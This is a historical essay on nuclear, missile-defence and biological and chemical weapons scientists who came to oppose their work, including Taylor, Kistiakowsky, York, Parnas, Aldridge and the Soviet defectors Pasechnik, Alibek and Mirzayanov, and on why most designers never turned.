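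In the part of the interview about his time at the Pentagon (also from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History), he gave Rhodes several reasons. There were 36,000 nuclear weapons in the world, far more than he had imagined. (His figure is close to later estimates of the world total. The American stockpile peaked at a little over 31,000.) He had not known that the United States kept weapons in Turkey, or how many places in Europe held others. Low levels of radiation could upset the weapons' guidance and control systems. He reviewed proposals from the government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which arrived on paper still damp from the copier, and thought them worse than a high-school essay. He had heard officials tell Congress things he knew they did not believe. He also hated the heavy American bombing of North Vietnam, which was going on at the time.

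Most of these discoveries concern how badly the government was managing its weapons. Taylor concluded that he wanted nothing more to do with the weapons and would try to get rid of them, though someone else could have accepted all the same discoveries and concluded that the government needed safer missiles, better arms-control papers and honest witnesses. He may have gone further because he had told his mother that the bombs were supposed to abolish war. For that to happen, somebody had to be keeping them under sensible control, and at the Pentagon he saw no sign of real competence in anything to do with them. If so, he changed his mind as much because he lost trust in the people managing the weapons as because he came to see them as immoral, although by 1992 he argued for abolition on moral grounds alone.

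In the spring of 1966 Senator Henry Jackson held a closed hearing on how American forces compared with Soviet ones. About ten officials testified, including the deputy defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and they told the senators there was no cause for alarm. Taylor knew that most of them were worried that a large nuclear explosion in space might disable the guidance of American missiles and send them tumbling. He spoke last, having suspected that nobody would mention this and decided the night before that he would.

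One of the officials who had kept quiet about the problem then congratulated Taylor and said it was time somebody told the senators. His boss grumbled that he would not have invited Taylor if he had known, and then cheered up. Nobody punished Taylor, and as far as he knew, nobody did anything about the problem. Speaking up took nerve, but what he said was not an argument for arms control, because a senator who heard that American missiles might fail could just as well have voted for more missiles.

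Taylor was unsure whether the hearing came before or after he changed his mind. When Rhodes asked whether it happened around the time he changed, he answered, "I think it was after that. It's hard to recall." His answer could mean that either event came later. If the hearing did, the lies told there cannot have caused the change, although he had witnessed other lies. A later change of mind would fit his 1996 essay, which dates his about-face to 1966. He told Rhodes he would like to find the classified record to check his memory.

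The financial cost of his decision is less in doubt. In the autumn of 1966 he moved with his wife and five children to Vienna, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has its headquarters, without a regular job. He had a contract to advise the US Atomic Energy Commission at $95 a day for up to 130 days, a maximum of $12,350, or about half his annual Pentagon pay. He used up the days almost as fast as possible. The Ford Foundation turned down his proposal for two years of research. He had no income for about a year, spent most of his savings for his children's college education, and woke at four in the morning worrying about when the next cheque would come.

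Taylor gave up so much that he probably meant what he said, even if he later misremembered dates. But he did not break with everyone from his old life. The contract came through James Ramey, a friend on the Atomic Energy Commission who had written the basis of Taylor's 1965 award citation. In Vienna, Taylor studied how thieves might steal plutonium and make a bomb from it. He also befriended a Soviet official at the agency, and an American intelligence officer began taking him to lunch about once a month to ask what he had learned.

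By 1992 Taylor had come to believe that his love of explosions was a disease, probably inborn, and that the only treatment was complete abstinence. He had discussed this with several psychiatrists, including Robert Jay Lifton. He thought that people with the same addiction were steering the whole country. This theory explains why he could not accept a small arsenal as a compromise, but it is weak evidence about other designers. Taylor was describing his own feelings, and many people enjoy difficult problems without being addicted to violence. Rhodes also helped develop the idea as they talked by comparing national leaders to drinkers who call themselves "social drinkers". Taylor said he found phrases like that very helpful.

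### Kistiakowsky and the war plan

George Kistiakowsky, a chemist, led the work on the explosives for the Nagasaki bomb. In the spring of 1945, naval intelligence officers told him and a few others at Los Alamos that Japan was nowhere near surrender. This persuaded him that using the bomb would be justified, as he recalled in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *George Kistiakowsky’s Interview*, which Rhodes recorded in 1982. He later came to think the briefing had been wrong.

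After the war he refused to work on the hydrogen bomb and turned down Edward Teller's offer of a senior job at Livermore. But in the 1950s he served on a committee under von Neumann that pressed the Air Force to build an intercontinental missile as fast as possible. The committee thought this was feasible because it expected the missile's hydrogen warhead to shrink to about a thousand pounds.

He explained this part of his career by two beliefs he later called naive: that intelligence could always be trusted, and that policymakers were wiser and better informed than he was. Until well into the 1950s he saw himself as a technical expert who helped them carry out their decisions. As he rose, he found that they often relied on distorted intelligence, some of it deliberately distorted. He listed the "gaps" officials had announced over the years in bombers, missiles, missile defence and nerve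 gas. He told Rhodes all this at 81, when he was angry about President Reagan's military build-up, so he may have made his younger self sound more innocent than he was.

His view of the war plan is better documented. He was President Eisenhower's science adviser in 1960, when the armed forces drew up the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the first plan to combine all American nuclear forces in one attack. At full strength, the attack would have sent more than 3,200 weapons against 1,060 targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies, according to *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004), a collection of the declassified papers. The historian Fred Kaplan, who saw Navy files that the government later closed again, put the planners' estimate at 285 million dead. The planners based their damage estimates on blast and left out fire and fallout, so the true number would have been higher.

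That February, Kistiakowsky had seen an early version of the thinking in a study for the National Security Council. It concluded that to "prevail" the United States would have to kill more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese. He privately found the overkill "appalling". In November he went to the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska with two assistants, George Rathjens and Herbert Scoville. Its commander, General Thomas Power, cooperated only because Eisenhower had signed a letter giving Kistiakowsky nearly the authority of a defense secretary. Rathjens later said he understood that the Navy had prompted the trip because it feared the plan would strengthen the Air Force (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986*).

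One member of the group, apparently Rathjens, asked for an atlas. In an interview kept by the Boston broadcaster GBH, he recalled looking for the Soviet city that most resembled Hiroshima. The plan assigned four weapons to that city. One had a yield of about 4.5 megatons, 300 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the other three were each over a megaton.

Kistiakowsky reported to Eisenhower that the planners' standards for damage led to overkill and unjustified demands for more weapons. According to his *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower*, the planners said they had used objective computer calculations, but at many steps they relied on judgement and in places discarded the computer's results. This did little harm as long as they had more weapons than they needed. Once they began to plan for the smaller force that might survive a surprise attack, the same wasteful methods would produce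 "evidence" that the country had too few weapons. A designer at Los Alamos who received a request for more bombs had no way of telling whether it came from a real danger or a poor method of counting.

But in the same memorandum Kistiakowsky wrote that the plan was the best anyone could expect under the circumstances and that the government should put it into effect. He asked only for a review before the next one. He also pointed out that the planners were following instructions based on Eisenhower's own approval of the February study. Eisenhower later told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". The aide with the atlas remembered Eisenhower as visibly upset and was astonished that he did not replace General Power. Eisenhower left office in January 1961, and the plan took effect that April.

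Several military commanders were shocked too. Admirals objected that fallout from so many weapons would endanger American forces and allies. General David Shoup, who commanded the Marines, protested that the plan would kill millions of Chinese even if China had stayed out of the war. These commanders wanted a less destructive plan and more choice about targets, and Kistiakowsky was asking for much the same in November 1960. All three scientists who went to Nebraska later worked for arms control, Rathjens in the Pugwash movement and Scoville as president of the Arms Control Association. What they saw there may have changed their minds, but Kistiakowsky had chosen the other two, and they may have had doubts before they arrived.

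After he saw the plan, Kistiakowsky advised the Pentagon for several more years, then broke with it in the late 1960s over the Vietnam War. Taylor also named Vietnam among his reasons. The war may have mattered to both men because it was happening in public. A scientist could hope that officials would improve the nuclear plan or never use it, but in Vietnam he could watch the same officials conduct a war.

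### York and the missing technical solution

York joined the Manhattan Project at 21, he recalled in the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Herbert York, 1988*. He thought he had left weapons work for good after the war, but returned when the Soviets tested a bomb in 1949. He directed Livermore from 1952 to 1958, then headed research and engineering at the Pentagon until April 1961. He never regretted helping build the first bomb, and The Week's *Herbert York* quotes him boasting in 1978 that "we ended the war".

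York described two turning points, according to the summary of GBH's *Interview with Herbert York, 1988*. The first came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, when Eisenhower decided that the United States needed arms-control talks as well as military preparations. The second came gradually at the Pentagon, as York realised that technology would never solve the country's defence problems. York therefore began to change his mind under a president who favoured talks, while Taylor and Sakharov had no such encouragement from above.

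York's job at Livermore was to make better warheads, and at the Pentagon he could see how officials decided how many the country needed. In February 1961 he attended the war-plan briefing for the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara. The planners wanted a 90 percent chance of severe damage to important targets. According to Burr, York explained that they could cut the force in half if they accepted 70 percent, but would have to double it to reach 99 percent.

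Suppose each weapon has a 68 percent chance of destroying a target and a 32 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. Two weapons both fail about 10 percent of the time, so two give a 90 percent chance of success. Four all fail about 1 percent of the time, which gives 99 percent. The second weapon adds 22 percentage points, while the third and fourth together add only 9. Whoever chose the required chance of success therefore determined the size of the arsenal, and nothing about the Soviet Union determined which percentage they chose.

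In 1964 York and Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's former science adviser, wrote in *Scientific American* that both superpowers were gaining military power and losing security, and that the dilemma had no technical solution. York developed the argument in his book *Race to Oblivion* (1970). That April he gave senators a detailed example in *Herbert York's statement to Subcommittee on Arms Control, under Senate Foreign Relations* (York, 1970). The Soviet Union had placed about 70 missile interceptors around Moscow. The United States was responding by fitting each missile with several warheads aimed at separate targets, which would add about 5,000 warheads. Even if every Soviet interceptor worked perfectly, the Soviet Union would face thousands more warheads than before. It was now testing multiple warheads too, and American officials cited those tests as a reason to build their own missile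 defence.

American designers had also helped start this cycle. York said that they had developed multiple warheads largely to beat the missile defence that other American designers were working on, and he suspected that they liked the more complicated version partly because it let them show off their skill. As head of research he had been responsible for both programmes, while a scientist on either one would have seen only the problem he had been given.

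York also used his knowledge of weapons to challenge a claim about American intentions. Officials said American multiple warheads were too small to destroy Soviet missiles in their concrete silos. York told the senators that accuracy mattered far more than explosive power. A warhead that lands three times closer to a silo can be 25 times weaker and do the same damage. If American missiles became twice as accurate as people then assumed, which he thought likely, a single Minuteman warhead would have a 95 percent chance of destroying a silo. Soviet planners would have to expect this, and they might decide to launch their own missiles as soon as radar showed an attack. American lives would then depend on how well Soviet computers could recognise a false alarm.

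It is hard to tell how much of this York believed while he was still at the Pentagon. According to an abstract of his memoir *Making weapons, talking peace*, he left because of a heart attack and the change of administration in 1961, and his explanation of his move from weapons to arms control leaves the reader with a "puzzle". His public criticism came after he left, which fits what Lifton called retirement syndrome, the habit of criticising one's past work only on leaving it. Unlike many retired critics, he went back into government to act on his views. Kennedy gave him a post at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1962, and Carter chose him in 1979 to lead the American delegation at talks on a full test ban.

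John Foster, Taylor's old rival, later held both of York's jobs and would have seen the same arithmetic and the same competition between programmes. Yet he defended missile defence and multiple warheads before Congress while York was telling the Senate to stop them. The comparison is imperfect, because York served a president who wanted talks and Foster served later presidents, but it is a strong reason to doubt that access to the facts was enough to change a designer's mind.

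### Garwin and the argument over abolition

Richard Garwin had as much access as any of them. He worked on the first hydrogen bomb in his early twenties. With Taylor and Carson Mark, the head of the theoretical division, he invented something at Los Alamos that was still secret in 1992. He later advised the White House and the Pentagon. Garwin argued against missile defence from the 1960s and for a ban on nuclear tests, yet he consulted for Los Alamos for about four decades. He fits the definition of a convert, but he never left weapons work as Taylor did or broke with the Pentagon as Kistiakowsky did.

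One possible reason is that nothing took Garwin by surprise. Taylor spent years working on his own designs and then discovered the whole arsenal at once, while Garwin had moved between laboratories and government committees since his twenties. Garwin also had a job at IBM, which left him freer to give unwelcome advice. If this guess is right, a designer who discovers the arsenal suddenly may leave, while one who learns about it gradually may become a critical adviser.

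Taylor wanted rapid abolition, but Garwin, Bethe, Mark and nearly everyone in Pugwash disagreed. He wanted the United States to disarm alone if necessary. He said he knew of nobody else with military research experience who agreed with him about the speed.

Taylor's best argument was a comparison with chemical and biological weapons, which Garwin and the others strongly supported banning. If Iraq had anthrax, he asked, should the United States keep anthrax to spread among Iraqis? He thought the answer was plainly no, and that the world should threaten countries that broke the bans with other severe penalties. He put the question to a physicist friend he called Sid, evidently Sidney Drell, who replied that nuclear weapons were "absolute weapons". Taylor complained that Sid could never explain what this meant.

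Drell may have meant that only nuclear weapons can deter a nuclear attack. A country without anthrax can still deter an anthrax attack with its other forces. If every country gave up nuclear weapons and one secretly kept twenty, the others might have nothing to threaten it with. This is the usual argument for keeping a small deterrent, and it is why Rotblat wanted to leave one with the United Nations, an idea Taylor could not stand. The argument is good if the goal is to prevent nuclear war, but it did not persuade Taylor, who thought the threat itself was wrong even if it worked. These men all knew what the bombs could do, but they still disagreed about how far to disarm.

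### Did the advisers protect the system they criticised?

Taylor thought his friends did not go far enough. The historian Benjamin Wilson is harsher. In *Strange Stability* (2025), he argues that the elite scientists who set out to control the arms race ended up serving the military-industrial complex, the armed forces, contractors and laboratories that depended on that race. Their main idea was stability, meaning that neither side should be able to gain by striking first. That is a reason to oppose missile defence, but also to buy submarines, stronger silos and better warning systems. Scientists who held clearances and consulting contracts could recommend these purchases and still think of themselves as critics.

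York's and Kistiakowsky's writings offer evidence for this. In his 1970 statement, York gave both countries advice on how to build their arsenals, asking them to design their strategic weapons so that neither would be tempted to strike first. Kistiakowsky called the war plan excessive but told the president to adopt it. Each man may also have made the system look more reasonable, because officials could say that independent scientists had examined it.

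The best reply is that it would probably have been worse if York, Garwin and Kistiakowsky had refused to advise presidents. Presidents would then have listened to Teller, Foster and General Power rather than to Taylor. Access also helped the critics inform Congress. York could explain to senators how accuracy offset explosive power because he had run the programmes, and Bethe and Garwin's case against missile defence helped Congress to challenge it. The advisers sometimes opposed the president, too. While serving on President Nixon's science advisory committee, Garwin testified against a supersonic airliner that Nixon wanted, and Nixon later abolished the committee.

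Both sides of this dispute rely on guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and the results of York's campaign partly support each. In April 1970 he told the Senate that missile defence and multiple warheads were inseparable and that the Senate must stop both. The 1972 treaty strictly limited missile defence, which was a real achievement, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on to deploy thousands of multiple warheads. Wilson's criticism seems fair if he means that the advisers left most of the arms race in place, but less fair if he means that outsiders could have achieved as much without them.

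Kistiakowsky came to a view close to Wilson's. From 1977 he chaired the Council for a Livable World, which supported Senate candidates who favoured arms control. In a farewell article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1982, the month he died, he told readers to forget about official channels and organise a mass movement for peace.

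## Does the same change happen with missiles, missile defence and biological and chemical weapons?

People who worked on missiles, missile defence, and biological and chemical weapons also came to oppose them, but their reasons varied more than the bomb designers' reasons did. Robert Aldridge, a missile engineer, had a change of values similar to Theodore Taylor's. Several critics of the American missile defence programme of the 1980s mainly objected that it would not work or that its backers exaggerated, and one of them stayed in weapons research. Three Soviet scientists exposed programmes that their government had agreed to give up.

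### An engineer and the accuracy of his missiles

Robert Aldridge joined Lockheed in 1957 and spent sixteen years designing missiles for American submarines. By the early 1970s he led a group working on re-entry vehicles, the parts of a missile that carry the warheads to their targets. In a 1976 essay reprinted in the Fellowship of Reconciliation's *Robert Aldridge Presente*, he recalled telling a colleague, soon after he started, that building the missile was what God most wanted him to do.

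The essay traces his doubts to a talk with his eldest daughter about campus protests against Dow Chemical, which made napalm for use in Vietnam. She worried that students would soon demonstrate against his work too. When he defended deterrence and asked how the United States could stop while the Russians were racing, she said that someone must have the courage to start.

After that he paid more attention at work. His colleagues often talked about contracts and overtime but seldom about preventing war. He saw a task force whose job, as he understood it, was to get around arms negotiations. A trend towards greater accuracy and explosive power made him "really uneasy".

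A missile that threatens cities in retaliation does not have to be very accurate, because a nuclear warhead can land some distance from the centre of a city and still destroy it. Herbert York had explained to the Senate that destroying a missile in its silo depends mainly on accuracy. But a country that has just launched an attack has already emptied many of its silos, and Aldridge concluded that a submarine missile accurate enough to hit silos was for striking first. In a 2008 interview that Dundas quotes in *Founding a Nonviolent Community at Bangor, Washington*, he said that silos and command posts were "things you would not hit in a retaliatory strike".

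Aldridge was right about the direction of missile technology. *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* (Spinardi, 1990) describes how the missile's accuracy let the Navy move from threatening cities towards attacking military targets. Aldridge's larger claim, that the United States would soon be able to disarm the Soviet Union, is more doubtful. *First Strike!* (1983), a sympathetic review of his book in The Peace Calendar, objected that a successful first strike would also need near-perfect defences against surviving missiles and bombers and a near-perfect way to destroy submarines. Nobody could test all this beforehand. The reviewer did accept that the American military wanted a first-strike capability. Accurate missiles are also useful in retaliation, since an attacker may hold some missiles back, so accuracy alone does not prove an intention to strike first.

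York warned senators of much the same thing in April 1970, though the Fellowship of Reconciliation, a pacifist organisation, credits Aldridge as the first to warn of this in the 1970s.

Aldridge took several years to leave. He had ten children, six of them still at home, and had studied for his degree while working full time. He joined a Catholic peace group and, as he put it, built bombs as a profession and worked for peace as a hobby. He half hoped that the FBI would notice and cancel his security clearance, so that he wouldn't have to make the decision himself. In August 1972 he and his wife, Janet, went to Honolulu to support three activists on trial for pouring blood on files at an air base. One of them, the theologian James Douglass, was the first person with children Aldridge had known to give up a career on moral grounds.

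After Christmas the family spent four days in a mountain cabin, reading and talking about how they would manage. Aldridge gave notice on January 2, 1973, and Janet later took a part-time job. Some colleagues told him they agreed and would have liked to leave too, but needed the security. Having a family was therefore a reason for some people to stay, but Aldridge's family had raised the question and then shared the hardship of leaving.

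He wrote the essay three years after leaving, for a religious pacifist magazine, and put his daughter's remark before his worry about accuracy. But in the 2008 interview he gave the first-strike problem as his reason for leaving. If the essay is right, he found the technical evidence after he had started looking for reasons to doubt his work. In 1974 he visited Douglass and his wife Shelley and showed them on a map where the Trident submarines would be based. They helped found a protest group the following January, and a 1978 rally near the base drew 4,000 people.

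### Software that nobody could trust

In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was supposed to do this, and Hans Bethe was one of many scientists outside the programme who criticised it.

David Parnas, a computer scientist, had consulted for the US Navy since the early 1970s and had worked on the navigation and weapon software of a fighter jet. In May 1985 the SDI office invited him to join a panel on the computing the system would need. He resigned on June 28 and submitted his objections in eight short essays, which he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

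Parnas explained that engineers have two ways of making sure a design will work. They can use mathematics to rule out surprises if small changes in input always cause small changes in output, or they can test every possible state if there are only a few. Neither method works for a large program, because it has far too many states to test and a tiny change in input can produce a completely different result. Programmers therefore rely on realistic trials and on fixing the errors that turn up in use. Parnas noted that programmers had left debugging notes on the walls of trucks carrying military computers in Vietnam.

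Programmers could not test SDI's software under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack, and the battle would be too short for anyone to correct it. The program would have to tell warheads from decoys whose characteristics the enemy could change on the day of the attack. It would run on a network of computers and sensors, some of which the attacker might already have destroyed. Programmers also could not work out the heaviest possible load in advance, so they could not be sure the calculations would finish in time.

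Parnas told the Los Angeles Times, in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel*, that he did not believe anybody would build the system. His essays argue more carefully that the software might work the first time, but nobody could be confident of that beforehand. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (Parnas, 1986), he added that a country which could not trust its defence could not abandon deterrence, so SDI could not achieve Reagan's goal.

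The panel he had left disagreed. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that suitable software could be built with technology achievable within several years, though it called battle management the most important problem in strategic defence. It recommended a system of loosely coordinated parts, so that tests on a few parts would indicate how the whole would perform. It also expected much less of the first version, which would mainly make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. A defence can do that without being trustworthy, so the panel had a reasonable answer for a modest system. It did not have one for the system Reagan had described, because testing the parts separately would not reveal which decoys the enemy was going to use.

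In 1985 Parnas insisted that his conclusions were not political and that he did not object to weapons development in general. By January 1987 his views had changed. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (Parnas, 1987), he said he would not work on nuclear weapons for any country and wanted no further contracts with the US military, although he was surprised that he had not lost his existing ones. He said SDI had opened the eyes of "even the voluntarily blind like myself".

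In 1985 Parnas criticized one project, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), on technical grounds. Two years later he was calling for an end to the arms race, and in 1990 he became president of the Canadian group Science for Peace, according to his curriculum vitae. His colleagues' reaction seems to have contributed to this change. Scientists who knew that Reagan's version of SDI was not real had repeatedly told Parnas that the program was good for their laboratory.

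### The X-ray laser

Roy Woodruff ran weapons research at Livermore, including work on the X-ray laser, a proposed weapon that would use a nuclear explosion in space to fire beams of X-rays at missiles. He came to believe that Edward Teller and a colleague, Lowell Wood, were giving policymakers "overly optimistic, technically incorrect" information about it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Teller Gave Flawed Data on X-Ray Laser, Scientist Says* (1987), he also charged that the laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, knew the information was wrong and would not let him send corrections to Washington.

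Woodruff gave up his post in 1985 without making any of this public. He resigned just after the magazine *Science* reported serious problems with the laser. *Research Scientist Resigns Administrative Post at Weapons Lab* reported his statement that the two events were "absolutely unconnected". This may have been literally true, since his quarrel with Teller and Batzel had started before the article, but the statement helped keep the dispute inside the laboratory.

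In April 1987 Woodruff filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran Livermore. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, records that he accused Batzel of reprisals. Newspapers learned of his charges that October. Woodruff said the laboratory had forced him out of his post and reduced him to entry-level status, and the university promised him a job of "suitable" rank (*Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*). The energy secretary then came to Livermore and warned weapons scientists against disagreeing in public, saying Woodruff's criticism had damaged the laboratory (*Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*).

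The auditors only partly supported Woodruff. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) found that laboratory managers, including Woodruff, had made statements similar to most of those he complained about. It also found that he had written letters to clarify one scientist's claims but had held them back at Batzel's request. A congressman called the report biased and demanded that GAO retract it, but GAO refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989). The managers' similar statements make Teller and Wood look less unusual, but they don't excuse Batzel for stopping the letters.

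In 1990 Woodruff moved to Los Alamos, Livermore's rival, and told the Los Angeles Times (1990) that the dispute "of course" had something to do with his move. He suffered for speaking up, but he wanted accurate reporting about a weapon, not limits on it, so he does not count as a convert to arms control.

Peter Hagelstein is harder to classify. He created the basic theory of the X-ray laser. Time reported that he came to Livermore as a 20-year-old student, hoping to make lasers for medical and biological research, and found himself in a "bomb shop". In 1986 he left for a teaching post and non-military research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He sold his house, told the laboratory he had the flu and went into hiding, according to The Scientist's *So They Say*.

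Hagelstein refused to say why he left. He may have had a crisis of conscience, or he may just have wanted to do the research he had hoped for at 20. *‘Star Wars’ Project Dealt Blow as Key Scientist Quits* (1986) reported that his colleagues at the institute said he had problems with Livermore's management style. He did not argue publicly for limits when he left.

Richard Ruquist had been enthusiastic about missile defence for years before SDI. He changed his mind largely through his work, as scores of technical analyses convinced him that it was a terrible mistake. In *Why I Walked Away From Star Wars* (Ruquist, 1988), he explained that he resigned from a major contractor in February 1987 to be free to criticise the programme.

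### The campus pledge

Most of the scientists who protested against SDI had never worked on it. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois started petitions that grew into a national pledge. In the version published by the American Physical Society, signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They reasoned that SDI officials wanted prestigious universities to take part because this would help the programme win support in Congress, so a scientist who took the money would be endorsing the programme whatever he privately thought of it.

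The organisers circulated the text among their colleagues for about a year. By May 13, 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed it, according to Physics Today. They included majorities in 59 physics "research departments", as the organisers defined them. Kogut, who had started the Illinois petition, later put the total at nearly 7,000 in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program* reported that 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments had signed.

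It can be hard to refuse a colleague who asks for a signature. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina urged caution about putting pressure on other researchers, though he was deeply worried about SDI himself. But a Cornell vice-president told Physics Today that he saw no real threat to scientists who wanted the work. A poll helps to check whether the petitions reflected real opinion. The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI* reported that another group at Cornell had surveyed 663 members of the National Academy of Sciences in relevant fields, and that 78 percent of those who responded strongly doubted that SDI could be made survivable and cost-effective. Doubting a programme is easier than refusing its money, but the doubts were evidently common among scientists who had not been asked to sign anything.

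Most signers gave up little by taking the pledge, because they had other sources of funds. The programme also had no shortage of applicants, as a recruiting drive in the spring of 1985 had brought in about 3,000 inquiries. Lisbeth Gronlund later said that such protests had a real political effect, but she had co-written the Cornell petition and so was not a neutral judge.

### Soviet scientists and secret programmes

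The Biological Weapons Convention already banned the work of Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek. It has been in force since 1975 and forbids countries to develop or produce biological weapons. The Soviet Union was one of the governments that held the treaty's official texts, but it ran a large secret programme through Biopreparat, a network of laboratories disguised as a civilian organisation.

Pasechnik directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes. In the autumn of 1989, while visiting Paris, he asked for asylum at the British embassy. A former British official told PBS that his team had suspected violations throughout the 1980s but could not substantiate them until Pasechnik arrived. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the work in 1992, though The Spectator (1993) reported signs that somebody was disobeying the order.

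Pasechnik's motives are harder to establish than the information he provided. He gave his first interview, to The Spectator and the BBC, more than three years after defecting, when he had good reason to present his decision as one of conscience. He could have gone to the embassy for the prospect of a better life in Britain. Unlike Klaus Fuchs, who helped another country get a weapon, Pasechnik exposed a broken promise. But he gave evidence to an intelligence service, which is not quite the same as arguing for arms control.

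Alibek was Biopreparat's first deputy director, responsible for about 32,000 employees at 40 sites. Soviet officials assumed that the United States was also secretly breaking the treaty, which gave him and his colleagues a version of the race argument. In December 1991 he visited an American military laboratory in Maryland with orders to bring back evidence of this. He found none, according to a review of his memoir in The New York Review of Books. He says he then resigned from the army and went home to Kazakhstan. Joseph Rotblat had also decided to leave in 1944, when he learned that the rival programme he feared did not exist.

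Alibek may have had other motives. The Soviet Union broke up within weeks of his visit, so he would have had to think about his future anyway. He told RFE/RL that officials in Kazakhstan pressed him to resume weapons work and that he refused. He told The Independent that the KGB had him followed. Fear could explain why he left for the United States in 1992, but not why he turned down the work. His own word is the only evidence that he refused.

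In 1998 Alibek called for mandatory inspections of Russian sites and better defences against biological attack, according to The Dartmouth's *Russian official warns of biological weapons* (1998). The following year he told Congress that his goal was to help eliminate the danger of these weapons (Alibek, 1999). He also became president of a company that did biodefence work for the American government (PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon*), so he stood to gain if officials took the threat seriously. That is a reason to be cautious about his warnings, but not to doubt that the programme existed. Pasechnik had described it before him, and *Vladimir Pasechnik, 64, Germ Expert Who Defected* (Saxon, 2001) notes that the two accounts agreed.

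Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist, had worked for more than 25 years at a secret chemical weapons institute in Moscow. He had also headed its counterintelligence department, according to The Moscow Times' *Court Overturns Award for Mirzayanov*, so he had been responsible for protecting the kind of secret he later disclosed. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fyodorov, wrote in the weekly *Moscow News* that Russia had tested a powerful new chemical weapon. No treaty yet banned its development, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993. But the tests appeared to violate Moscow's agreement with Washington to destroy such weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*.

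Mirzayanov had become involved in Russia's democratic movement, and the article also warned about poor safety at the institute and dangerous stocks elsewhere (Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia’s Novichok ‘conspiracy’*). His publisher's *Biography of Dr. Vil Mirzayanov* says he first tried to change things through the usual channels at work, without success. He might also have wanted revenge, since the institute had dismissed him seven months earlier. But he had already published a shorter article in 1991, and his wife told the Los Angeles Times (1992) that he lost his job because of it.

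The security service arrested Mirzayanov in October 1992 for revealing state secrets, held him for eleven or twelve days and then put him under house arrest. *Post-Soviet Sakharovs* (Waller, 2016) describes how the government used a secrecy decree against him retroactively. In January 1994 he refused to attend his closed trial, which he called a Stalinist farce, and went back to prison. The case then collapsed. Russian officials repeatedly denied that they had continued to develop new chemical weapons, but three experts had testified for the prosecution that the weapons existed, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vil Mirzayanov*. The government could hardly claim he had invented the story while prosecuting him for revealing a secret.

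The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported a Russian newspaper's claim that Russia could legally keep the weapon under the new treaty because it was not on the treaty's list of banned substances. Mirzayanov argued that it was unlisted because Russia had kept it secret. The Russian newspaper exaggerated the loophole, since the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not. But inspectors rely on the lists to decide what to check, so the omission did make cheating easier. Mirzayanov nevertheless supported prompt ratification, according to FAS.

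### Broken promises and technical flaws

A legal ban changes what a dissenter has to prove. Aldridge had to convince people that more accurate missiles were dangerous, and a reviewer who shared his politics could still disagree. In his secret 1967 letter, Andrei Sakharov had to show that restraint on missile defence served Soviet interests. Pasechnik only had to show that his laboratory's weapons work existed, because his government had already agreed to ban such work. Even the weaker agreement that Mirzayanov could point to led Russian officials to deny the facts instead of defending the weapon.

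But a ban does not seem to create many dissenters. The biological treaty had been in force for 14 years when Pasechnik defected, and thousands of people were still working for Biopreparat. Some may not have known what their work was for. Others, like Alibek, could tell themselves that the Americans were cheating too. Appealing to the treaty also meant revealing a state secret, and Pasechnik and Alibek exposed Biopreparat only after leaving the country.

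A technical objection is less demanding. Parnas and Ruquist could use the skills their employers paid them for, and colleagues could check their reasoning without sharing their politics. But better technology can remove a technical objection. This happened in 1951, when a new design for the hydrogen bomb led several of the bomb's opponents to help build it. Woodruff might have been content with an X-ray laser that worked as advertised. By 1987, though, better software would probably not have won Parnas back, because he thought the US military was likely to misuse even perfectly reasonable weapons.

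## Why do most weapons scientists never turn?

In 1987 Hugh Gusterson, an anthropology graduate student who had once campaigned against nuclear weapons, moved to Livermore to study the people who designed them. He found that many of them had thought about the ethics of their work and believed it prevented war. Scientists who believe this have no obvious reason to leave, even if critics dispute it.

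### Living among the designers

Gusterson got the idea for the study from a high-school debate, where he argued for a freeze on the arms race against Thomas Ramos, a Livermore designer. He was shocked to find that he liked Ramos, he told Claudia Dreifus (2002) in *Finding Rich Fodder in Nuclear Scientists*.

Gusterson had no security clearance, so he could enter the laboratory's cafeteria but could not watch anyone work. He started with one contact, a student's father, who spent three hours telling him his life story and then named five colleagues, who referred him to others. Over about two years he shared houses with three laboratory employees, went to a different church most Sundays, and joined the laboratory's singles group and its baseball and basketball teams. His book *Nuclear Rites* ends with comments by nine of the people he studied (Yee, 1998).

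This method is better evidence of how designers explained themselves than of how many held each view. Interviewees tend to recommend their friends, and a scientist with serious doubts had good reason not to discuss them with a stranger writing a book.

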